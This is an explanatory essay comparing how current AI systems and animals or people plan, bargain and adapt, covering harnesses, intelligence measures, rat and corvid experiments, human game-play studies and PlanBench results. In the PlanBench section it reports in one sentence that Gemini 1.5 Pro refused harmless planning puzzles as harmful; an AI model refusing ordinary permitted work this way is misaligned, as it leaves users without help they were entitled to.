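# Can current AI systems plan, negotiate and reason adaptively in open-ended settings, compared with biological intelligence?

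## What does it mean for an AI system to plan, negotiate or adapt?

People and some animals plan, negotiate and reason adaptively when the next step is not obvious. Planning means working out a sequence of actions before taking them. Negotiating means reaching terms with someone who wants something different, and reasoning adaptively means changing course when things don't go as expected. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have wanted machines with these abilities since the 1950s, but for decades their most famous successes could each do only one thing. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, for example, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not do anything else.

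In *The limits of machine intelligence*, published in *EMBO Reports* in September 2019, Shevlin, Vold and colleagues defined general intelligence mainly as learning and flexibility, using the same mental resources for many different tasks. By that measure, they argued, the best artificial systems fell "dramatically short of the wide-ranging general intelligence found in many animals". AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, learned from millions of games against itself but could not apply what it had learned to any other domain. They saw no reason in principle why machines could not close the gap, and allowed that bigger networks with more computing power might be enough. They expected to learn within the next decade whether the field needed new ideas.

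Seven years of that decade have passed, and AlphaGo is no longer the right kind of system to judge by. Developers have since built general-purpose models that work in language and code, trained them to reason at length and connected them to tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, records gold-medal-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. It also lists tasks that most experts agreed no system could do, including independent projects lasting several days and mathematics that requires novel insight. That list is based on evidence up to December 2025, and work done in 2026 has made the entry on mathematics out of date and the entry on long projects partly so.

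### The systems in question

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of adjustable numerical connections, that developers first train to predict text. It learns a broad range of information from billions or trillions of examples. Developers then train it further by rewarding useful answers and correct solutions. A reasoning model is a language model that has also learned, during this further training, to write out many intermediate steps before it answers.

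The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference between models with and without reasoning using a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answers "sugar cube" and then justifies the answer line by line. A reasoning model first tests a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the riddle, rules out the pencil and the candle because they fit some lines badly, and answers "coffee bean". The extra steps take computing time when the model is used, so the same model can do better or worse depending on how much time its operator allows.

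A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt what they do next. The software that turns a model into an agent is called a harness, or scaffold. It composes the model's instructions, passes its requests to tools such as a web browser, keeps its notes and repeats the loop of action and feedback until the task is over.

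Whether a model shows an ability at all can depend on its harness. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a case in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see every hand except their own, where added steps for reasoning and checking turned failed coordination into reasonable play. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that changing only the harness raised scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, though the better harnesses also used more computation. The question "Can this model plan?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the harness, because the answer can depend on it, much as a person's score on an arithmetic test can depend on whether they have a notepad.

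### Planning, negotiation and adaptive reasoning

A planning problem has a starting state, a set of possible actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action can occur, and effects, which are the changes it makes. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, where each action's preconditions hold at the point it occurs.

Suppose a courier is at the depot with a parcel in the van, and the goal is to have the parcel inside a customer's storeroom. The storeroom is locked and the key is at the customer's office across town. The courier can drive to any address. The courier can collect the key, but only at the office, and can put the parcel in the storeroom only when standing at its door with both parcel and key. The plan has four steps:

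1. Drive to the office.
2. Collect the key.
3. Drive to the storeroom.
4. Put the parcel inside.

A courier who heads straight for the destination reaches a locked door after one step. To avoid that, the courier has to think about the last action before taking the first. Step four requires a key that is at the office, so the courier has to go there first, even if it is in the wrong direction.

This kind of reasoning requires a world model, an internal representation of how a situation works that lets a planner predict what an action would do. The number of possible action sequences also grows quickly with their length. With *b* actions available at each step, there are *b*ⁿ sequences of *n* steps, so ten actions give 10,000 four-step sequences and 10²⁰ twenty-step sequences. Planners consider only some of these, and much of the skill in planning is knowing which to ignore.

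Behaviour that looks planned may come from habit. A courier who drives the same route every morning could go through the steps without thinking, and an onlooker could not tell this from planning until somebody moved a key the courier needed. Experiments on animal planning, like good tests of machines, therefore put the subject in an unfamiliar situation.

Negotiation is a search for terms that both sides prefer to walking away. Suppose an employer would pay a candidate up to 60,000 a year, and the candidate would refuse anything below 52,000. Any salary *p* between those limits leaves both better off than no deal, the employer by 60,000 − *p* and the candidate by *p* − 52,000. The two gains add up to 8,000, so if salary is the only issue, one side can gain more only if the other gains less. Adding a second issue can increase the total. If working from home one day a week is worth 3,000 to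 the candidate and costs the employer 1,000, including it raises the total to 10,000. Finding such trades is hard because neither side knows the other's limits and each has a reason to misstate its own. A negotiator may plan, but the result also depends on the other side's plans.

Adaptive reasoning means forming beliefs, goals and plans, and revising them when a situation differs from what one expected. Suppose a courier expects an office to be open but finds it closed, so the delivery plan no longer works. The courier might keep the goal and phone the customer about a spare key, or might change the goal and leave the parcel with a neighbour. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, distinguishes two degrees of novelty, "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns". Software trained on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs deals with known unknowns when it sorts new ones, because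 each picture is new but the type of variation is familiar. A household robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would have to deal with unknown unknowns, which are situations its designers never foresaw.

These definitions concern what a system does and what its choices depend on, and leave open whether it is conscious. Everyday words such as "plan" and "believe" easily suggest more than that, which is one reason Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, ask for careful and consistent language when comparing artificial and biological intelligence.

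### Three ways to be open-ended

In an open-ended setting, at least one of the rules, the goal and the standard of success is not fully specified in advance. When the rules are unknown, the agent has to find out what its actions do. When the goal is unknown, it has to find out or decide what to aim for. When the standard of success is unclear, informed people may disagree about whether the result was good, even after seeing it.

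| Setting | Rules | Goal | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Known | Known: checkmate | Agreed |
| Blocks puzzle (restack blocks into a given pattern, one at a time) | Known | Known | Agreed |
| Video game without instructions | Unknown at the start | Unknown at the start | Fixed by the game, but hidden from the player |
| Salary negotiation | Conventions known, the other side's limits hidden | Partly open: each side has to weigh pay against other terms | A deal should beat walking away; no agreement on which deal is best |
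| Research project | Partly unknown: nobody can be sure which methods will work | Open, and liable to change on the way | Often disputed among experts |

How difficult a task is doesn't depend on how open-ended it is. Chess is extremely hard but completely closed, while choosing a present for a friend is fairly easy but has no agreed measure of success. So even if a machine beats very strong opponents at chess, that is weak evidence about how it would do on the lower rows of the table.

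The lack of a standard makes measurement especially difficult. AI researchers mostly compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that requires a right answer. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on 117 people, covering matters such as irony, moral permissibility and social situations. Participants agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time on average, but only 45% of the time on the benchmark about supportive language, where guessing would have produced 50%. One remark had the official label "unsupportive", but people gave it a mean rating of 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive.

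Ying and colleagues chose these benchmarks because they test subjective judgement, so the figures do not apply to mathematics or programming. For subjective judgements, they propose comparing a system with the full distribution of human answers instead of a single answer key. This works for irony, but it is less clear what it would mean for a research project, where most people's opinions may be of little use and the experts are few and divided.

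### Skill, and the learning of skills

How much a system's success at a task shows about its abilities depends on how it acquired the skill. Chollet's central argument is that developers can produce skill at almost any fixed task by building in their own knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of practice. Playing chess well is good evidence of intelligence in a person, because people aren't born knowing the game and must learn it with general abilities that are useful for other tasks. The same inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill through built-in knowledge or massive practice. OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Within days of its opening to the public, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

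Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get a similar amount of practice on tasks that nobody prepared them for, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. His formal model separates the learning system from the "skill program" it produces, a frozen copy of what it can do at a given moment. A test on a familiar task measures the skill program and is weak evidence of how efficiently the system learns.

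Not everyone accepts this as the right yardstick, and Chollet does not present it as the only valid one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests built on the definition may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. From the side of biology, *A Matter of Time* (2026) objects that an organism has to stay alive while it learns, and that Chollet's measure ignores this. It offers as a first approximation

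V × ΔK / (C_data + C_energy + C_dev + C_time),

which is the gain in competence, ΔK, divided by its cost in data, energy, development and time, and multiplied by a factor V for how well the system keeps itself going. On this view a modest learner that maintains itself may be closer to a living agent than a far more capable machine that depends on others for its upkeep.

The choice between measuring skill and measuring learning efficiency matters a great deal for language models, because their training data contain a large part of what people have written. A model may bargain well because it was trained on thousands of accounts of bargaining. Someone who wants to know whether it can handle a contract will care about its skill, but in a comparison with a crow or a child, the amount of prior experience matters just as much.

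### Competence and performance

A single test can also mislead about the underlying skill. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and competence as the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite knowing the material because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily suspect language models of performing well without competence, but seldom consider that a model might be competent and still perform badly.

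In 2023 and 2024, researchers argued over AI models' performance on letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Models matched or beat the average human score, but their scores fell when other researchers shuffled the order of the alphabet. This seemed to prove that the models had no general grasp of analogy. The models' defenders replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which those models did poorly without a tool, and that the test had measured poor counting.

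The reply is fair, but a defender could easily excuse any failure in the same way. Millière and Rathkopf limit the excuse to factors that lower the score and are conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Counting is plausibly independent of analogy, but keeping track of a long sequence of steps is less clearly independent of planning. A system that loses its place halfway through a delivery has arguably failed at planning.

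Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish between behavioural evidence, evidence that a model internally represents the relevant facts, and evidence that it uses those representations to produce its answer. Researchers test whether a model uses a representation by altering it and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. As of October 2026, such evidence was scarce for language models and mostly absent for agents, so most claims about what agents can do are based on behaviour.

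### Which biological intelligence?

"Biological intelligence" covers many species with different strengths. Shevlin and colleagues point to communication and social learning in bees, long-distance navigation in migratory birds, and memory and tool use in corvids, the family of crows and jays. They also sort species by how they learn. Very many animals learn by association, while a smaller set, including bees, lizards and dogs, can also learn by watching others of their species. Working out how to do a task by reasoning about causes may be limited to humans and birds. They suggest drawing up an "intelligence profile" that lists each ability separately for a species or machine, because a single overall score would hide these differences.

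Fair tests are hard to design even among animals. An animal may fail because it lacks the ability being tested or because it cannot hold back an impulse, and a task that needs a grasping hand puts a dolphin at a disadvantage however well it thinks.

Human ability is uneven too. Chollet notes that people find near-optimal solutions to small puzzles that ask for the shortest route through a set of points, but when the puzzle asks for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point next. They also plan poorly more than a few years ahead. A machine could therefore match people on average and still differ from them on almost every task, which is why Ying and colleagues distinguish "human-level" (as accurate as people) from "human-like" (also similar in its errors and uncertainty).

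## How do animals and people plan, bargain and adapt?

Some of the most precise measurements of how people and animals make decisions come from simple games and mazes. They show that planning is only one of the ways a brain chooses what to do, and often not the main one.

### Habit and planning in people and rats

An animal forms a habit when an action brings a reward and the animal becomes more likely to repeat it. Researchers call this model-free choice because it requires no world model, while model-based choice is planning with one. Both usually lead to the same action, so telling them apart requires a task in which they lead to different actions.

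For *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues built such a task and gave it to 17 people. Players first chose between two symbols, A and B. A led to screen X 70% of the time and to screen Y 30% of the time, and B did the reverse. On either screen, players chose between two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying out money. Those chances drifted slowly, so players had to keep learning.

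Suppose a player picks A, lands on Y against the odds, and wins. A player acting from habit tends to pick A again, because A came before a win. A player who thinks about the odds should switch to B, because B is more likely to lead to Y. If the win raises the player's estimate of Y's value by *d*, the value of A rises by 0.3*d* and the value of B by 0.7*d*.

Over 201 trials each, the players as a group did some of both. To measure the mixture, Daw and colleagues assumed that a player values each first choice at

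*w* × (model-based value) + (1 − *w*) × (model-free value),

and looked for the *w* that best fitted each person's choices. The median was 0.39, so habit had more weight than planning. People varied a lot, and only 10 of the 17 showed the pattern that planning predicts. The figure also depends on the task. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) notes that the original version gave players little incentive to be model-based, so 39% is not a limit on how much people can plan.

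Neuroscientists can look for planning directly in rats' brains. The hippocampus, a region important for memory, contains place cells, neurons that each fire when the rat is in a particular spot. Researchers can tell where the rat is by recording many of these cells at once. When the rat stands still, the cells sometimes fire in a rapid sequence that corresponds to a path through other places. Researchers call this replay because the first sequences they found retraced earlier journeys.

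Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded up to 250 neurons at a time in four rats. The rats searched for liquid chocolate in an arena two metres square with 36 wells. On each trial they first had to find chocolate in an unpredictable well and could then get more at a "home" well, which changed only from one day to the next. For the first 19 trials of a day, the unpredictable well was new each time, so the rat had never made that trip home before.

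Before the rats set off, their place cells produced sequences lasting about a tenth of a second and covering between 40 centimetres and two metres of the arena. Sequences that began away from home ended at the home much more often than anywhere else, and they matched the route the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken. This also held for the new trips, so the sequences could not simply have been replays of earlier trips. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (August 2026) likewise found that sequences in the three seconds before movement differed according to where the animal was about to go.

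This is some of the best evidence that an animal considers a route before taking it, but it is correlational, because Pfeiffer and Foster did not block the sequences to see whether the rats would lose their way. They do cite earlier work in which disrupting such bursts of activity in awake animals impaired working memory. The arena also had no internal walls, and they left open whether the sequences could trace a route around obstacles.

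### Clever Hans and Morgan's canon

Most claims about animal planning are based on behaviour alone, which can be misleading. In 1904, crowds in Berlin watched a horse named Clever Hans answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed that Hans could calculate, and a commission of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions to which they did not know the answer, and Hans nearly always got these wrong. Hans also failed when he could not see the questioner. Pfungst worked out that questioners, without realising it, bent forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up when the taps reached the right number, and that Hans had learned to stop when they straightened up.

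Hans was quite good at reading people but not at arithmetic. Since then, experimenters have tried to keep anyone who knows the answer out of the subject's sight, or at least to check that the subject does just as well without them.

The other safeguard is a rule of interpretation that the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894, which says that nobody should credit an animal's action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open the garden gate by lifting the latch. Morgan had watched him learn to do this. Tony pushed his head through the railings in various places, lifted the latch by accident, and needed about three weeks to do it smoothly. A visitor who hadn't seen the learning might have concluded that the dog understood latches.

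Psychologists call this rule Morgan's canon, and it protects only against crediting animals with too much mental ability. If an animal reasons its way to behaviour that simple learning could also have produced, a researcher who applies the canon strictly will miss the reasoning. Morgan later allowed the richer explanation where independent evidence shows that the species has the ability. The canon has pushed researchers to design experiments in which the simple and richer explanations predict different behaviour.

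### Birds that save for later

A bird that flies south before winter may only be reacting to a present signal, so migration is weak evidence of foresight. Food storing allows a better test. *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* (Yong, 2008) describes an experiment by Caroline Raby and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, who kept eight western scrub jays in cages with a row of three rooms. The jays went without food overnight and spent the next morning in one of the two end rooms. One always had breakfast in it and the other never did. After three mornings in each, the jays unexpectedly received whole pine nuts in the evening, with trays of sand to bury them in. They put three times as many in the room without breakfast as in the other.

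In a second experiment, the jays got breakfast in both rooms, peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. When given both foods to store, they tended to put in each room the food they didn't usually get there.

The jays had only one chance to store food in each experiment, so they could not have learned from earlier rewards for storing it in the right place. But jays may just tend to spread each food around and put it where they have seen little of it before, which would explain their choices without planning. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) tested both explanations in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*. They changed the room on a three-day cycle and the food on a two-day cycle, so that a bird that anticipated the next morning and a bird that evened out past supplies would store food in opposite places. Their nine Eurasian jays did neither and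 spread the food evenly.

That result doesn't refute the scrub jay study, since it involved another species and a more complicated pattern to remember. But *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) reports that the original finding also failed to replicate in Canada jays. The finding rests on a few birds of one species, and Amodio and colleagues concluded that the mechanism behind this kind of food storing was still unknown.

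Jays also evolved to store food, so their success at it may be weak evidence of a general ability to plan. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) therefore tested five ravens on two tasks that ravens don't do in the wild. In one, they used a stone to open a box with food in it, and in the other, they traded a token with a person for food. After training, the birds could take something from a tray that held the useful object and three useless ones. The box or the trading partner would appear only 15 minutes later, in another place.

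The ravens chose and then used the stone in 79% of trials on average. They picked the token 143 times out of 144 and exchanged about 78% of those they picked. With a delay of 17 hours, they succeeded in 89% of trials with the stone and 96% with the token. When the tray also held a smaller piece of food that they could eat at once, they still took the useful object nearly three times in four, and every time when there was no delay. One female worked out how to open the box without the stone during the ninth trial, so the experimenters excluded her from the later stone tests.

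Kabadayi and Osvath argued that habit could not explain the ravens' choices, because every bird picked the right object on its first trial. They also argued that the ravens didn't value the object only for itself, because the length of the delay affected their choices.

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, disagreed, and backed this up with a simulation. Associative learning means learning which things and actions go with rewards. In Lind's model, an object that regularly comes before a reward becomes rewarding itself, just as the sound of a clicker does for an animal in training. Each time one thing follows another, the learned value *w* of the first changes by

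Δ*w* = 0.2 × (*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*),

where *u*′ is the inborn value of what comes next and *w*′ is its learned value. Good food has an inborn value of 6. The person who hands it over therefore rises to 1.2 after one trade and 2.16 after two, and comes very close to 6 after 35, which is the number of training trades the ravens had. The token comes just before the person, so it gains value in turn. By the time of the test it is worth far more than the snack on the tray, which Lind set at 2. A simulated raven picks the token because it is the most valuable thing there, without representing the future at all.

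Lind ran this model with 500 simulated animals. Like the real ravens, they did well at first, did worse when the snack appeared, and became nearly perfect when the delay was removed. With the stone, they did somewhat worse than the real birds. The model also accounts for the first trials, because the object had already gained its value during training. A simpler version, in which objects could not become rewarding in themselves, failed completely.

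Osvath and Kabadayi had already answered similar criticism in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (2018). As Lind quotes them, they define flexible planning as making decisions about a future the animal cannot currently sense, in a domain for which it has no predisposition. Lind replies that the simulated animals meet this definition too, so the disagreement is partly about what "planning" means. The ravens planned if it means acting now for a later benefit, but the experiment cannot show whether they imagined the later situation. Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, concluded that the experiment does not demonstrate planning. *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013), an earlier study of chimpanzees and orangutans, acknowledged that its apes might have picked an item only because it had brought them so many rewards.

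A more direct reply would be an experiment in which an animal can't succeed just by picking the object it values most. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020) addressed this objection and reported that crows chose the right tool for the particular task ahead. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) gave crows problems in which they needed one tool to get another and each stage was out of sight of the next. The crows also had to avoid an apparatus containing a useless tool. A review, *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020), describes these crows as planning up to three steps ahead. Lind's simulations do not cover these experiments or the food-storing ones.

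Lind also asks why people readily accept that associative learning can beat humans at chess and Go but dismiss it as an explanation for what birds do. The comparison is only partly right, because those programs also searched ahead through possible moves. It is still a useful warning against attributing the same behaviour to foresight in a raven but to mere training in a machine.

### The detours of a spider

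Planning a route does not seem to require a large brain. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* hunt other spiders, often by taking detours during which they lose sight of the prey. In 2016 Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson tested 15 species of *Portia* and related spiders. Each spider started on top of a tower, from which it could see two boxes, only one of which contained prey. Water, which the spiders avoid, surrounded the platform below, so they could reach a box only by climbing down and taking one of two winding walkways. From the ground they could no longer see the prey, and some had to walk past the start of the wrong walkway to get to the right one. All 15 species chose the right walkway more often than the wrong one.

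The spiders must have remembered something from the view at the top, but perhaps not much. In 1999, Michael Tarsitano and Richard Andrew studied how *Portia* looks over its routes before setting out. The spider's gaze appeared to follow two rules: keep turning in the same direction while a path continues, and turn back at a gap. By the end, the spiders were looking mostly at the route without a gap, and they tended to take it. If this is right, the spider does most of its planning while it looks, and never has to compare two complete routes in its head.

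### Bargaining without words

Some animals settle conflicts of interest, although they cannot haggle over a price. In a 2009 study by Alicia Melis, Brian Hare and Michael Tomasello, pairs of chimpanzees chose between two joint tasks. One task gave both chimpanzees the same amount of food, for example five pieces each, while the other gave one chimpanzee ten pieces and its partner one. Neither got any food unless they worked on the same task. Dominant chimpanzees preferred the unequal task because they would get the larger share.

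The pairs cooperated in 78% to 94% of trials, depending on the experiment, and the subordinate got the equal split in 22% to 56% of them. Rank mattered a great deal but did not fully determine the split, because the dominant partner needed the subordinate's help and the subordinate could hold out. This is real bargaining in the sense that each side loses something if the other refuses. It is also very limited, since the chimpanzees could only choose between two deals set by the experimenters.

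On coral reefs, cleaner wrasse eat parasites off other fish, their "clients", but they prefer to eat the clients' protective mucus. Redouan Bshary and colleagues found that cleaners treat clients differently depending on where else the clients can go. Some clients range over several cleaning stations and tend to switch to another if a cleaner bites them or makes them wait. Others can reach only one cleaner. When both kinds arrive together, the cleaner usually serves the roaming client first. As in the salary example, the roaming client gets better service because it can go elsewhere. Clients with no alternative sometimes chase a cleaner that cheats them, which makes it behave better next time.

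Cleaner fish need not understand any of this. In 2012 Lucie Salwiczek, Bshary and colleagues turned the situation into a test with two plates of food, one of which disappeared if the animal didn't eat from it first. Adult cleaners quickly learned to start with that plate, while most of the capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and orangutans still had not after 100 trials. Young cleaners had trouble with it too. This suggests that the adults had learned the rule from their daily work on the reef, and that a species can bargain well in a setting it knows without being generally cleverer than species that do worse.

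Human language removes several of these limits. Two people can discuss things that are not in front of them, ask what the other wants, and make an offer that holds only if the other does something in return. They can trade a day at home against part of a salary, which two chimpanzees could not do even if both wanted to, because neither could propose it. People can also agree to take turns, so that whoever loses today wins the next day. Taking turns doesn't depend on language alone. In 2016, Melis and colleagues found that children from about age five took turns at a reward that only one partner could have each time, while chimpanzees did not take turns and tended to stop cooperating.

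Language also lets people learn new situations much faster. The ravens needed 35 trades before the token test, but a person can learn the rules of a new game from a few sentences and form a sensible opinion of it before playing. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026), Collins, Zhang and colleagues showed 238 people written rules and an empty board for games they had mostly never seen, and asked how likely each side was to win. People's estimates explained 62% of the variation in the results of perfect play across the 78 games for which the researchers could work those results out.

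### How far ahead people look

Planning in people is easiest to measure in board games. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible positions, so nobody can think it through to the end, but it is simple enough for researchers to model how people play.

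Researchers fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model gives a position a rough score by counting patterns of pieces. It then follows the most promising line of play a little further, drops moves that score badly, and updates its scores. It misses some patterns at random to imitate lapses of attention. The model predicted 41% of moves correctly on positions outside the fitting data, far above chance. The squares it evaluated resembled those that players looked at.

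In the best-fitting model, people looked four to six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, or two to three turns each. This is probably too high, because the later moves in the model's plans are only roughly worked out, and the model often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing, which people tend not to do. When van Opheusden and colleagues let the model stop earlier, the estimated depth fell. The players also reported looking less far ahead than the first estimate.

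Practice made people plan deeper, and it improved their attention at least as much. Over five sessions, 30 players gained 90 points on a chess-style rating. In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of those points and overlooking fewer patterns accounted for 46. In another experiment, players with 20 seconds per move planned deeper than players with five, but they played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

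People who are new to a game look even less far ahead. Collins and colleagues had 302 people play games from a set of 121 variants, each only once. In 37 of 41 games, a model that looks one move ahead and checks whether the move helps the player or blocks the opponent explained their choices better than one that looks about five moves ahead. The one-move model did worse on tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and on variants in which completing a row loses. Deeper models did about as well towards the end of a game, when fewer moves were left. All the games were variations on a familiar type, so people might behave differently when they first try a truly unfamiliar game.

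People can also search deeper when a problem requires it. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) gave people puzzles that required looking between one and eight steps ahead. Their first attempts, before they began to backtrack, best matched a planner that looked just as far ahead as the puzzle required. Similarly, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) found in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* that people spent more time on a chess move when thinking was more valuable.

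A machine that planned like a person would therefore pick out the few options worth considering, look further ahead when the problem required it, and think again after each step, because a short plan soon runs out or goes wrong. It would not have to look twenty moves ahead. Four-in-a-row players reconsider after every reply, and Pfeiffer and Foster's rats had to learn the location of a new home well each day. People and animals mostly plan this way, so a machine that makes a long, perfect plan for a puzzle with known rules is doing something impressive but different. A courier who plans the route carefully but keeps pushing at the locked storeroom has failed to reconsider when the plan went wrong.

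## Can AI systems find a plan when the rules and the goal are given?

In classical planning, the planner knows every relevant fact at the start, each action has one known result, nobody else acts, and the goal stays the same. The courier's problem with the locked storeroom is of this kind. Chess is not, because it has an opponent, and neither is a rat's search for chocolate that moves. Researchers have good software for classical planning problems and can check any answer automatically, so these problems are a clean test of whether language models can plan.

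### How to write down a planning problem

Researchers describe planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Each problem has two files. The domain file lists the possible actions, with their preconditions and effects, and the kinds of fact that can be true. The task file lists the objects, the goal and the facts that are true at the start.

A favourite domain is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time to build towers on a table. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, use it to introduce the language. The action for putting down a block looks like this:

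```
(:action put-down
   :parameters (?ob)
   :precondition (holding ?ob)
   :effect (and (on-table ?ob) (clear ?ob) (arm-empty)
                (not (holding ?ob))))
```

The question mark means `?ob` is a variable that can stand for any block. The precondition is that the hand is holding the block. Afterwards the block is on the table with nothing on top of it, and the hand is empty. Everything else stays as it was.

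A planner is a program that reads the two files and searches for a plan. General planners such as Fast Downward and LAMA contain no information about blocks or couriers. They estimate how far each situation is from the goal and explore the most promising situations first. LAMA also uses landmarks, which are facts that every successful plan must make true at some point, such as the courier having the key.

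A validator has an easier job, because it only checks a plan that somebody else has made. It starts from the initial facts and goes through the actions in order. If an action's preconditions hold, it applies the effects and moves on, and if they don't, it rejects the plan. At the end it checks whether the goal is true. Suppose a red block is on a blue one, a yellow block is on an orange one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one. A valid plan has four steps:

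| Step | What must be true first | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Take yellow off orange | Hand empty, yellow on orange, nothing on yellow | Hand holds yellow, nothing on orange |
| Put yellow down | Hand holds yellow | Yellow on the table, hand empty |
| Pick up orange | Hand empty, orange on the table, nothing on orange | Hand holds orange |
| Put orange on red | Hand holds orange, nothing on red | Orange on red, hand empty |

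Without the second step, the plan would fail at the third, because the hand would still be full. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave this problem to OpenAI's GPT-4, it found a six-step plan that also unnecessarily moved the red block from the blue one to the table. The validator accepted the plan because it reaches the goal.

Finding any valid plan can be far easier than finding the shortest one. A planner can solve every Blocksworld problem by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up, which takes at most four actions per block. To find the shortest plan, it has to work out which of those moves it can skip, and no known method does this quickly for every large problem. Most tests of language models accept any valid plan.

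### The argument that language models can't plan

The main Blocksworld set in PlanBench has 600 tasks, each with three to five blocks and a solution of 2 to 16 steps. GPT-4 solved 34% of them. Valmeekam and colleagues also made disguised versions, in which misleading words or random strings replace the names of the objects, facts and actions. The rules stay the same, so the disguise makes no difference to a planner. On the version with misleading words, known as Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved 4% of the tasks when given one solved example, and one task out of 600 without an example. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer, on the grounds that a response would be harmful.

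Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who helped create PlanBench, concluded from such results that language models retrieve approximate plans from what they have read and cannot work out new ones. He, Valmeekam and colleagues made this argument in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). They argued that new names shouldn't matter if the models were reasoning from the rules. They also argued that real reasoning should take longer on harder problems, whereas the computation a model spends on each word doesn't depend on how hard the question is. They suggested that people overlook this because they confuse knowledge about planning with plans. For example, a model's sensible outline for a wedding can pass for a plan because nobody checks whether each step makes the next one possible.

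They also argued that models can't reliably check their own plans. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. Its results got worse when it criticised and revised its own answers, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati argued that training a model on more plans wouldn't help either, because the model would only be retrieving plans from memory.

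Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, a framework in which a language model suggests a plan, an outside verifier checks it and reports any errors, and the model tries again. If the verifier is sound, every plan it accepts is correct.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Within a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati had tested it on PlanBench (*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, 2024). It solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld tasks and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. When random strings replaced the names, it solved 37.3%, while earlier models had solved none. Valmeekam and colleagues accepted that o1 was a different kind of system, an "approximate reasoner" rather than an approximate retriever like its predecessors.

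o1-preview was still unreliable. It solved only 23.6% of 110 larger tasks that needed at least 20 steps, even with the ordinary names. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) also tested it on 55 small puzzles from Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a grid, and it solved seven. Running o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 Blocksworld tasks, while Fast Downward solved all 600 on a personal computer in a fraction of a second each.

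### Language models catch up with the planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, used a much harder test. They published the paper in November 2025 and later added newer models. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks. Each model received the PDDL files, a checklist of common mistakes, and two solved examples from other domains. It had one attempt at each task, without tools, and a validator checked its plan.

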